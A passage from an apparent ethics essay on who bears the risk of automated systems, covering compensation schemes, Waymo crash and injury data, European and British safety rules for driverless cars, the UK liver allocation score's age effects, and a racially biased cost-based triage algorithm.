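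People also appear to add up expected deaths. Krügel and Uhl asked 1,011 Americans about a trolley heading for five people that could be diverted towards one. When all five were sure to die, 92 percent would divert it. When the trolley had only a 20 percent chance of killing the five, 49 percent would. In that case there is one expected death on either track, so people who were simply counting expected deaths might split evenly. The answers were much the same when the scenario involved an empty automated car passing road workers, with a risk of at most 1 percent.

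### What surveys can show about right and wrong

Surveys can show that many people accept a trade, but not that the trade is right. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected almost 40 million judgements from around the world, participants strongly preferred sparing the young to sparing the old. An older pedestrian could reasonably object to software that acted on this preference, however many people shared it. Critics discussed in Krügel's 2024 dissertation add that public preferences might be racist, and that surveys record people's choices without testing their reasons. Brändle and Schmidt would therefore treat the results as evidence of what people believe, but not as enough to justify a policy.

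Krügel and Uhl give surveys a larger role. Under some contract theories, imposing a risk is permissible only if the people affected have agreed to it. Krügel and Uhl suggest that training software on the judgements of a representative sample could count as putting a public consensus into practice. Respondents would also answer before they were in danger, when it is easier to be impartial.

But the average of many people's answers does not show that each of them agrees. In Krügel and Uhl's sample, 93 percent had a driving licence and 78 percent drove at least twice a week. Such a sample could be representative of Germany and still be weak evidence of what people who never drive would accept. If the city wants to know whether walkers accept the open design, it should ask them separately, tell them that their risk will rise by 15 in 100,000 a year, and offer them the cautious design as an alternative.

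### Gains that could pay for the losses

If walkers and cyclists refuse, the city could offer them money. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners could compensate the losers fully and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay.

Suppose everyone in the city would pay $100 a year to remove a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and would take on that risk for the same amount. Each walker or cyclist would then want $1,500 a year to accept the open design, or $150 million a year in total.

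| Open design compared with | Value to all car travellers | Needed to compensate walkers and cyclists | Left for each car traveller after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated cars | $500 million | $150 million | $389 |
| Cautious design | $180 million | $150 million | $33 |

The open design passes the test in both comparisons. If the car travellers actually paid compensation, each would owe about $167 a year and still be better off, and the walkers and cyclists would consider themselves no worse off. An ex ante contractualist could then accept the open design even when the cautious one was available. If nobody pays, the test shows only that the total gain exceeds the total loss, which does not answer the walkers' objection.

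The result also depends on how much compensation people ask for, and people often want more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one. If each walker or cyclist wanted more than $1,800, the open design would fail the test against the cautious one. The test can also make moving danger onto poor people look efficient, because someone who badly needs money may accept a risk for less.

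### Why pay the person who is hurt?

Suppose the city pays every walker and cyclist $1,500 each January. In March one of them loses a leg when an automated car hits her, and the city tells her it has already paid her for the risk. Endörfer thinks this response would be callous, and that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why.

He returns to Jeb, the Amish farmer injured by debris from a plane, who was one of ten million people with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for it. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured, or they could pay 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more to the injured. Both schemes would cost $5 million on average, and both are worth 50 cents to each person before anyone is hurt. Ex ante contractualists judge a policy by people's prospects at that point, so they have no reason to prefer the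 first scheme. If the payment to everyone rose to $1, they would have to prefer the second scheme, under which Jeb would receive only $1 for the injury to his arm.

Ex post contractualists avoid this result because they consider the harm itself. Endörfer considers four ways in which ex ante contractualists might reach the same conclusion:

- **A duty to help.** People should help someone in serious need if they can do so at little cost to themselves. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it covers his whole loss, ex post contractualists can also permit flying, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage over theirs.
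- **Fear.** People under the flight paths might worry about ending up injured and uncompensated. Endörfer thinks this fear would be slight for such a small risk, and that a slightly larger payment to everyone would make up for it.
- **Risk aversion.** Most people would rather have insurance than its average value in cash. Endörfer replies that at some price, perhaps $10,000, they would take the cash.
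- **Paying both.** The airlines could give everyone 50 cents and each injured person $500,000. But a payment of $1 to everyone would be worth just as much beforehand, so the problem returns.

The first reply seems better than Endörfer allows. If the duty to help is generous, flying can be permissible on both views, but the ex ante view can still explain why Jeb should get the money. Once he is injured, whether to pay him is a new decision, and he has far more at stake in it than anyone else. Frick's decomposition test, which evaluates each choice by people's prospects when it is made, would support paying him.

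Endörfer's answer about risk aversion is also weak at the figure he gives, because paying $10,000 to ten million people would cost $100 billion. Even if 100 million passengers shared the bill, each would owe $1,000 instead of five cents, and could reasonably object. But most people would probably accept a few dollars for a one-in-a-million risk, in which case his answer works.

The philosopher Yunmeng Cai holds that compensation is part of what justifies imposing a risk at all. *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022) points out that many common risks result from a society's own choice of institutions, whereas theories of social insurance usually treat risks as given and ask whether the state should help with them. Cai's *Risk and justice* (2023) adds that exposing people to risk sets back their interest in autonomy.

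As Endörfer explains Cai's view, people can reasonably reject a risky practice if a safer one would bring similar benefits. If no such alternative exists, the practice must come with guaranteed compensation that reduces victims' harm to a reasonable extent. So the city would have to consider the cautious design first. It could not use a compensation fund to excuse a danger it could have avoided while keeping similar benefits.

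### Paying without proving fault

The United States has run a scheme of this kind for vaccines since 1988. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A tax on each dose pays for it, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

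An injured person files a claim against the government in a federal court and doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within a set time after vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. For other injuries, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused them. Awards cover medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The family of someone who dies can receive $250,000. The programme usually pays the claimant's lawyers even if the claim fails. By 2025 it had compensated about 12,000 claims, dismissed about 13,000 and paid out more than $5 billion.

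A similar fund would suit the city because nobody can tell which 15 of the 25 pedestrians and cyclists killed each year would have lived without automated cars. If families had to prove that their relative was one of the 15, most would get nothing. A fund that paid $1 million for each of the 25 deaths would cost $25 million a year, or about $28 for each car traveller. The city could collect the money from the companies and charge more to those whose cars hit more people, because a company paying a flat charge would save nothing by making its cars safer for pedestrians.

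The comparison with vaccines is limited because most people who get a vaccine can expect to benefit from it, so the programme mainly has to help the few who are harmed. The open design puts the city's walkers and cyclists in more danger than before, and a fund for victims' families would do nothing for the rest of them.

### What money cannot repair

Robert Nozick said that compensation is full only if it leaves a person no worse off than they would have been without the harmful act. No payment can do that for someone who has died. The $1 million would go to the family, who have suffered a loss of their own, and the victim would get nothing. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* therefore argues that compensation can correct an unfair distribution of reversible harms but necessarily fails for irreversible ones, so a society has a duty to regulate the risks of irreversible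 harm fairly in advance. For the open design, that means spending money to prevent deaths where possible, for instance by building separate cycle paths, before setting any aside for the bereaved.

Money can also be an inadequate remedy when the injury itself is minor. Endörfer notes that people can object to stigma, discrimination or a threat to their autonomy even after full compensation for the resulting harm. If a platform deleted harmless posts written in a minority dialect and sent each writer a small payment, it would still be treating their speech as worth less than other people's.

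## Judging automated driving

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles in American cities for an assessor to fill in at least the injury figures in a real before-and-after table. Waymo has the best data and, unlike its competitors, publishes detailed figures for how far its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities.

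### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, released a comparison of Waymo with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent for the reduction.

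Deciding which crashes to count was hard because companies had to tell the federal regulator, NHTSA, about almost any contact, while drivers fail to report more than half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving Waymo and other companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. These were judgement calls, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a crash, which made Waymo look worse.

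| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin difference comes from IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026); the paper itself gives 3 percent. We can learn almost nothing about Austin from either figure, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been about half the human rate.

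The study also leaves out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures too, so the comparison is fair for ordinary streets. But 22 percent of the human drivers' crashes happened on freeways, and the study does not measure how Waymo would perform there.

Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and 81 percent of those damaged only property, compared with 55 percent when the car had people in it. This is one reason why Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, a larger difference than for crashes in general. Having fewer people in danger is a benefit, although Teoh and colleagues note that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse it. But an empty car protects only the people who would otherwise have been inside it, and a cyclist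 it hits is injured just as badly. Total injuries could therefore fall even if the cars drove no better than people and pedestrians were no safer.

The human drivers in the study include drunk and distracted ones. If careful drivers crash a third less often, as Goodall's estimate suggests, Waymo's crash rate would still be about 53 percent lower than theirs.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

The IIHS study had too few crashes to show whether risk had shifted onto people outside the cars. Waymo had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high.

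Waymo has since published data for 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026. In a post that September, it reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. The reduction was 93 percent for injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 percent for those with cyclists and 82 percent for those with motorcyclists.

Pedestrians and cyclists both appear to be safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers, so these data do not show a shift of risk onto either group. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the estimate depends heavily on how Waymo calculates what human drivers would have done.

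Waymo adjusts the human crash rates in two main ways. It raises them to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In Phoenix, the adjusted rate is 1.95 human injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.33 in the IIHS study, and the correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain the difference. In San Francisco, the rates are 6.71 and 1.27, and the same correction explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to location, since IIHS used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the crowded streets where its cars drive.

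Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but we can see how much the result depends on it by applying the IIHS human rates directly to Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, Waymo's estimate | Human drivers, at IIHS rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 23 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 14 |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 14 |
| Anyone | about 182 | about 1,023 | about 404 |

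The last column is probably too low, because it ignores unreported crashes and the busier streets where Waymo operates. Waymo still did better in every row. The difference for pedestrians is far too large to be due to chance. For cyclists, 9 crashes instead of 14 could easily be due to chance, so the reduction may be much smaller than 86 percent, but there is no sign that their risk has increased.

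More traffic could change this. Robotaxis drive some distance empty between passengers, and cheap rides may attract people who would otherwise take a bus. Suppose two robotaxi miles replaced each human-driven mile. Pedestrian injury crashes would still be about 85 percent lower on Waymo's estimate, but cyclist crashes would rise from 14 to 18 using the IIHS rates. The cyclist calculation combines two pessimistic assumptions, but it shows why a regulator should track total traffic as well as crashes per mile.

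Automated driving could also shift risk onto the people driving behind a Waymo, since a cautious car may brake when they don't expect it. Waymo reports 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169, a smaller reduction than for most other kinds of crash.

Waymo says at least 841 people avoided injuries, but 841 is the net difference in crashes. Some of the people hurt in the 182 crashes that occurred might have been safe if humans had been driving. If so, more than 841 crashes were avoided and there were a smaller number of new ones. Because the risk to each broad group has fallen, this would change who was hurt without shifting risk between those groups.

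By the rule of three, ruling out a rise in pedestrian deaths would take around 1.2 billion miles of driving with no such deaths. Waymo has driven less than a quarter of that distance, so for now an assessor has to rely on injury data.

### Children near schools

Pedestrian injuries could fall sharply overall while rising for some pedestrians. Suppose children make up 5 percent of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers would then have injured children in about five crashes. If all seven of Waymo's pedestrian crashes had involved children, children would have been in more danger than with human drivers, even though pedestrian crashes fell by 93 percent. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Waymo's figures by road user do not separate children from adults.

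In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because it could let them drive past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Austin's school district had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated the software. The cars did not hit any children in these incidents, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem.

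This does not prove that Waymo made the journey to school more dangerous, because human drivers often pass stopped school buses too. An assessor would need to know how often each kind of driver passes a stopped bus when it encounters one. Still, a software fault can affect every car in a fleet, and the children who use those buses have a particular reason to object to it. Teoh and colleagues mention another case, in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry.

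### Emergencies

Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches one of its cars, so it leaves out patients harmed when a robotaxi delays an ambulance. The Verge Today (2026) reported that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such incidents seldom appear in the data that companies must send to the federal government.

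A two-minute delay can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding, but isolated reports are not enough to tell whether patients as a group are worse off. Human drivers also block ambulances, and if robotaxis prevent enough crashes, fewer injured people will need one. A city could measure the effect by having ambulance crews record every delay and its cause. Until then, the row for emergency patients should be marked "unknown" instead of zero.

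### People whom detectors miss

A car can also endanger people in a particular group by failing to detect them. When the British government asked for evidence about automated vehicles in 2025, most of those who answered a question about protected groups raised this worry. The government's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles*, mentions children, who are harder for sensors to detect because they are short, as well as wheelchair users, people with guide dogs and people with darker skin. Respondents mostly reported concerns rather than measurements, and some said there was little direct evidence. None of the 80 respondents was a disability organisation.

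In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight programs that detect pedestrians in camera images and found that they missed a markedly larger share of children than of adults. This is a good reason to test commercial cars in the same way, but it does not show that those cars hit more children. Waymo's cars also use laser sensors and radar, and they get many chances to detect a person they are approaching.

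A direct test would be fairly cheap. A company could drive its cars past dummies of different heights, skin tones and postures, including some in wheelchairs, by day and night, and publish the distance at which the car first recognised each one.

### Other cities and other companies

Later data have largely removed the concern about Austin. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and it reports an injury crash rate 84 percent below that of human drivers. The smallest reduction in any of its five cities was 65 percent, in Los Angeles. But none of these cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

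In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that American results would carry over to London's complicated streets. The committee heard about hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and poor coordination with emergency services. It also found that the vehicles on trial were not accessible to wheelchair users, and that companies planned to run them without a driver who could help disabled passengers. Wheelchair users could therefore face any new dangers from the cars without being able to ride in them.

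The evidence about other companies is much weaker. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Both companies closed their programmes. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but they could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked comparable mileage figures. The United States still has no national rule requiring companies to publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a company is shifting risk onto pedestrians or even increasing total harm.

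### What the German, European and British rules require

Even if a regulator had good data on every group, its decision to approve a car would depend on which rule it applied. The rules that European governments and their advisers have proposed lead to different conclusions about the city's open design.

The easiest test to pass comes from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, whose 2017 code requires a positive risk balance, meaning that the cars must cause less harm than human drivers. The open design passes, with 65 deaths instead of 100. The code also bans sacrificing bystanders, but this rule covers how a car should behave when a crash is unavoidable. It doesn't protect the city's pedestrians from the open design, which doesn't instruct any car to choose a victim.

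The European Commission's experts were stricter in 2020, recommending that no category of road user face more risk than from conventional driving. The open design fails this test because it raises deaths among walkers and cyclists from 10 to 25. The recommendation is not binding, and it would rule out some designs that most people would probably want, such as a car that saves hundreds of travellers but kills one additional cyclist. A similar rule for airbags would have kept the first passenger airbags out of cars because they endangered children, at least until manufacturers had made them safer.

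The European rule also depends on the choice of categories. If a design killed five more pedestrians and five fewer cyclists, a regulator who combined the two groups would see no change in deaths.

Britain's rules combine the legal standard of careful and competent driving with a weaker protection for groups. The sixth of the ten principles in the government's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, is that the cars should improve road safety for everyone while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

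| Rule | Open design | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017: less harm than human driving | Passes, 65 deaths against 100 | Passes, 68 against 100 |
| European experts, 2020: no category at greater risk | Fails, walkers and cyclists go from 10 to 25 | Passes, they stay at 10 |
| Britain: as safe overall as careful drivers | Passes narrowly, 65 against about 67 | Fails narrowly, 68 against about 67 |
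| Britain, 2026 draft: no disproportionate increase for any group | Almost certainly fails | Passes |

The third row roughly assumes that careful driving would cut the city's deaths by a third, so differences of one or two deaths are not reliable. But the example shows that a regulator who looked only at the total could approve the open design and reject the cautious one. The British draft avoids this by adding a separate test for groups.

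The meaning of "disproportionate" is unclear. The open design would raise the risk to the city's walkers and cyclists by 150 percent while lowering everyone else's, which looks disproportionate. A company could reply that the 15 additional deaths are in proportion to the 50 deaths the design prevents among car travellers, but that reply is much weaker when the cautious design is available. A smaller increase would be harder to judge. If a design raised deaths among walkers and cyclists from 10 to 11, the European experts' rule would exclude it, but the British principle might not.

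The consultation document's explanation of the principle is also stricter than the principle itself. According to the explanation, the government believes that an overall improvement "should not come at the expense to safety of any groups", which would forbid any increase in a group's risk, not only a disproportionate one. The final version should make clear which the government means, preferably with an example.

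Another difficulty is that the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, but will have little crash data at that point. The government rejected a numerical safety target partly for this reason, and plans to judge vehicles mainly by how they behave in tests. Examiners can check whether a car gives a cyclist enough room, but they are unlikely to notice that a whole fleet will kill 15 more people a year in a large city. The government must also report each year on how authorised vehicles perform. That report could reveal such a rise, but only if companies record injuries separately for each group, which several respondents to the 2025 call for evidence asked for.

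### After the British consultation

In 2025, before the government wrote its draft, 59 people and organisations answered a question about protecting groups, and 85 percent of them wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The few who disagreed argued that international rules already covered the matter, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety.

The consultation on the draft closed in September 2026. ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, called the draft a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its own response by early December. According to the Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027.

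Driverless taxis could arrive sooner. In April 2026 the government presented regulations for a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services (Lightwood, 2026, *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme*). Companies have been testing in London and aim to carry passengers before the end of the year. The national government issues the permits but needs consent from Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants Transport for London to publish guidance on when it will consent, and it has promised to do so but has not given a date. The guidance could require injury figures for each group of road users from the first day of service, without waiting for Parliament.

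### How the ethical views apply to Waymo

Judged by total harm, there is a strong case for letting Waymo continue on the streets where it already drives. Waymo estimates that it prevents about three injury crashes for every million miles it takes over from human drivers. At the lower IIHS rates, it still prevents nearly one. Delay would therefore mean more injury crashes, though the benefit would be smaller if most passengers had switched from buses.

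Ex ante contractualists should reach the same conclusion about pedestrians and cyclists in general, because neither group seems to face more risk than before. A pedestrian would have a stronger objection to banning the cars than to allowing them. In the open design, by contrast, pedestrians lose so that people in cars can gain.

The answer may be different for smaller groups, such as children who use school buses. Under Frick's decomposition test, leaving the cars on the road after discovering a fault is a new decision. Waymo could not justify the risk to those children by pointing to injuries prevented elsewhere, because it could keep its cars away from school buses until the repair worked and still prevent most of those injuries.

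On the ex post view, automated cars are justified if the number of people affected can break ties between equally strong complaints, because the cars spare more people than they newly injure. A contractualist who does not let numbers break ties would find Waymo's record no more decisive than the 1,000 fewer deaths in Patrick Lin's thought experiment.

Rights theorists would ask whether the people exposed to the cars get a fair share of the benefits. Most pedestrians in Waymo's cities probably do, since they get safer streets even if they never ride. London's wheelchair users might not, if the cars recognised them less reliably and could not carry them. Under Hansson's rule, the city could reasonably refuse its consent until companies had tested how reliably the cars recognise wheelchair users and made a plan for carrying them.

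None of these views can justify a deployment if the company does not reveal how far its cars drive. Without the mileage, a regulator can't work out whether total harm has fallen, let alone whether a particular group is worse off. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the United States require every operator to report its miles by month and place, and whether anyone was supervising the car. To detect risk shifts, a regulator would also need each operator to report injuries by type of road user, with separate counts for children and disabled people.

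## Judging triage algorithms

Automated cars can make some people safer without putting anyone else in more danger, but triage software rarely can, because it ranks people for help that is too scarce for everyone. If it moves one patient up the waiting list for a liver, it moves others down, and some of them may die before another liver arrives. As long as the number of livers stays the same, a better ranking usually leaves some patients worse off, but it can still save lives overall because some patients can wait more safely than others.

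Britain's scheme for allocating livers from dead donors is a good test case because it has run since 2018 and officials publish regular figures. The British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026) reports that 584 adults were on the active waiting list at the end of March 2025. Before the scheme, each liver went to the transplant centre for the donor's area, which chose a patient by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Now a formula ranks most adult patients across the country.

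### How the liver score works

In 2013 transplant officials set up a working group to find the rule that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group chose to rank patients by *transplant benefit*, which NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines as how much longer a patient can expect to live with a particular liver than without a transplant. The rule favours people who will die soon without a transplant, unless they would also die soon with one.

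When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates each suitable patient's score:

1. It takes 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to a BMJ blog on medical ethics. The facts that NHS Blood and Transplant uses include blood tests, whether the patient needs kidney support and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours.
2. A statistical model based on earlier patients estimates the chance that this patient would still be alive on each day of the next five years without a transplant.
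3. Another model estimates the same chances if the patient receives this liver.
4. The computer adds up the daily differences and offers the liver to the patient with the highest total.

In symbols, the score is

(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (*a*₂ − *b*₂) + … + (*a*₁₈₂₆ − *b*₁₈₂₆)

Here *a*₁ is the chance of being alive on the first day with the transplant, *b*₁ is the chance without it, and 1,826 is the number of days in five years. The models are ordinary medical statistics, not machine learning like the software in self-driving cars, but they raise the same questions about who gains and who loses.

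The score is only one part of how livers are allocated. Patients who will die within days come first, and surgeons can decline a liver. Livers donated after the heart has stopped, rather than after brain death, still go to local centres, which choose the patient themselves. The computer also sets aside one in ten of the remaining livers at random for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whose suffering a survival forecast would not measure.

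### Why a five-year limit disadvantages younger patients

A transplant can give a young adult decades of life, but the score counts only the first five years. Suppose a liver could go to a 30-year-old who would live 2.5 years without it and 30 years with it, or to a 65-year-old who would live 1 year without it and 10 years with it.

| Period counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old | Who gets the liver |
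|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 4 years | The 65-year-old |
| 10 years | 7.5 years | 9 years | The 65-year-old |
| 20 years | 17.5 years | 9 years | The 30-year-old |
| Whole life | 27.5 years | 9 years | The 30-year-old |

The formula ranks the younger patient first only if it measures survival over more than 11.5 years. Both patients would survive five years with the liver, so a five-year score depends entirely on who would die sooner without it.

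Researchers in Edinburgh found much the same when they applied the formula to 1,808 patients from Scotland's transplant unit. By the standard measures, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317, compared with 706. The formula estimated that both groups would live about 1,600 days with a transplant, close to the maximum. Without one, it estimated 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient groups, quotes the researchers' conclusion that some older patients who were not ill enough to join the list would outrank many younger patients with very severe disease.

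A longer period would therefore remove only part of the disadvantage. Older people may really die sooner of equally severe liver disease, but the prediction could be wrong. Under the old rules, doctors tended to transplant the sickest patients quickly, so the records contain little evidence of how long those patients would have lived without one.

The charities say the scheme used a five-year limit because longer-term data were lacking when it began. That was a sensible reason to be cautious about forecasts, but the limit had the same effect as deciding that a patient's sixth year of life after a transplant was worth nothing.

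American officials faced the opposite problem with kidneys. A 2008 proposal to maximise the years of life gained from transplants would have consistently favoured younger people, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. Both countries wanted to get the most benefit from scarce organs, but the American formula counted benefits over a longer period. The rule the United States eventually adopted gives the best fifth of kidneys first to the patients likely to live longest, and relies much more on waiting time for the rest.

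### What happened to deaths on the waiting list

The main evidence for the British scheme is that a smaller share of patients now die while waiting. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports what happened to adults within a year of joining the list.

| Joined the list in the year from March | Died or became too ill | Had a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016, before the scheme | 11% | 67% |
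| 2018 | 6% | 74% |
| 2019 | 8% | 70% |
| 2020 | 12% | 61% |
| 2021 | 9% | 59% |
| 2022 | 9% | 60% |
| 2023 | 8% | 61% |
| 2024, first six months | 8% | 62% |

Of the 6,238 people who joined the waiting list in the years after the change, 534 died or became too ill for a transplant. At the earlier rate, about 680 would have, so roughly 150 people may have avoided this. The number fell even though a smaller share of patients received a transplant within a year, which suggests that the livers went to people who needed them sooner. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

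This was not a controlled experiment, though. The pandemic disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021, and medical care changed over the decade. The figures also include people who left the ordinary list because they had become ill enough for the super-urgent one, and some of them presumably survived.

The scheme's effect on different age groups is harder to judge. After it began, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates on the waiting list became similar across ages. Officials can reasonably defend that result, because the scheme did not leave younger patients more likely to die than older ones. But the rates could have converged because older patients' risk fell, younger patients' risk rose, or both. If younger patients' risk rose, the scheme shifted risk onto them, even if they ended up no worse off than anyone else.

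*The UK's liver transplant matching algorithm discriminated against young people* (2024), a Super Punch blog post, quotes a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The charities' response describes a patient who waited more than three years and became too ill to work before having a transplant at 39. A score that counts only days of life gives no weight to those years of illness.

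### Criticism and reform

In March 2023 a group of transplant specialists argued in a letter to the *Lancet*, a medical journal, that the formula produced implausible results and needed to be more transparent. That July they replied to the formula's defenders (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*). The health service later adjusted the formula after monitoring revealed an unintended effect on people with liver cancer.

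In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and two colleagues argue that the score appears to discriminate by age, and that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they become. They had previously argued that using predictions to make decisions about people has recurring flaws, and they present the liver score as an example of how minor technical choices can decide who lives.

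Local centres can still give these patients livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, so "unable" is too strong if it means that they have no other route to a transplant. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a 2025 review of the scheme, this has been a lifeline for some people with PSC, a bile-duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. But livers from such donors are about twice as likely to fail. A young patient who is too low on the national list may therefore have to accept a riskier operation, and the national waiting-list figures would not show the added risk.

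NHS Blood and Transplant replied to the BBC that somebody has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Both statements are true, but they don't address the complaint about age, because a scheme can save more lives than the old one and still be avoidably unfair. A better defence is that every alternative also disadvantages some patients. The old rule also used a formula, with fewer variables, and some of the scores used in other countries work badly for people with liver cancer.

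In 2025, a committee that reviewed the scheme recommended larger changes. According to PSC Support's response to the draft, the committee proposed a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and give extra points to patients whom the score serves badly. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to see how their priority was calculated and appeal against it. PSC Support welcomed the plan but complained that some changes agreed earlier had not been made after more than five years.

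In December 2025 Manas, the service's medical director for transplantation, announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the specialists who had criticised the formula in the *Lancet*. The service does not appear to have introduced the new score by early December 2026.

Ranking people by need may send a liver to a patient who will die soon even with the transplant, which ranking by transplant benefit was supposed to prevent. But the existing score's predictions about younger patients are so uncertain that we can't assume switching to a ranking by need would reduce the total benefit.

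The allocation of donor hearts has caused a similar dispute. On 2 December 2026, the NHS announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donors' hearts from the following week (The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). The change will make some adults wait longer, but children had previously ranked below adults for these hearts, and critics said they waited five times as long.

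More organs would help everyone. In July 2026 Britain's medical guidelines body recommended a technique that pumps oxygenated blood through a donor's liver before surgeons remove it, which the British Liver Trust says could allow hundreds more transplants. This is the closest transplantation comes to the city's cautious design. Unfortunately, Independent Living's *Organ donation* (2026) reports a sharp fall in the number of donors.

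### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The liver score is at least designed to predict what matters to patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an American triage program that instead ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Hospitals used it to choose which patients with complicated illnesses would get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier appointments. The program did not use race, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so the program rated them as less in need.

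At one large hospital, patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, meaning that 288 of every 1,000 places would have gone to different people.

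The researchers also trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced measured racial bias by 84 percent in a national dataset.

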